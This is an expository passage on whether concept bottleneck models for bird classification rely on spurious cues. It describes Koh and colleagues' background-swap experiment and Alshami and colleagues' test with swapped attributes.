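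A system can also give the right words for the wrong reasons, which is harder to rule out. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background in training, then swapping the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 63% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48–50%. The concepts helped because several species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training. Naming concepts therefore made the models rely less on the background, but they still relied on it to some extent.

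Alshami and colleagues ran a more direct test using artificial pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another. Six bottleneck designs detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, although five of them had recognised attributes in ordinary photographs with at least 95% accuracy. The models had probably learned which attributes go with each species. When shown a familiar bird with a new wing colour, such a model may recognise the species and output its usual wing colour.
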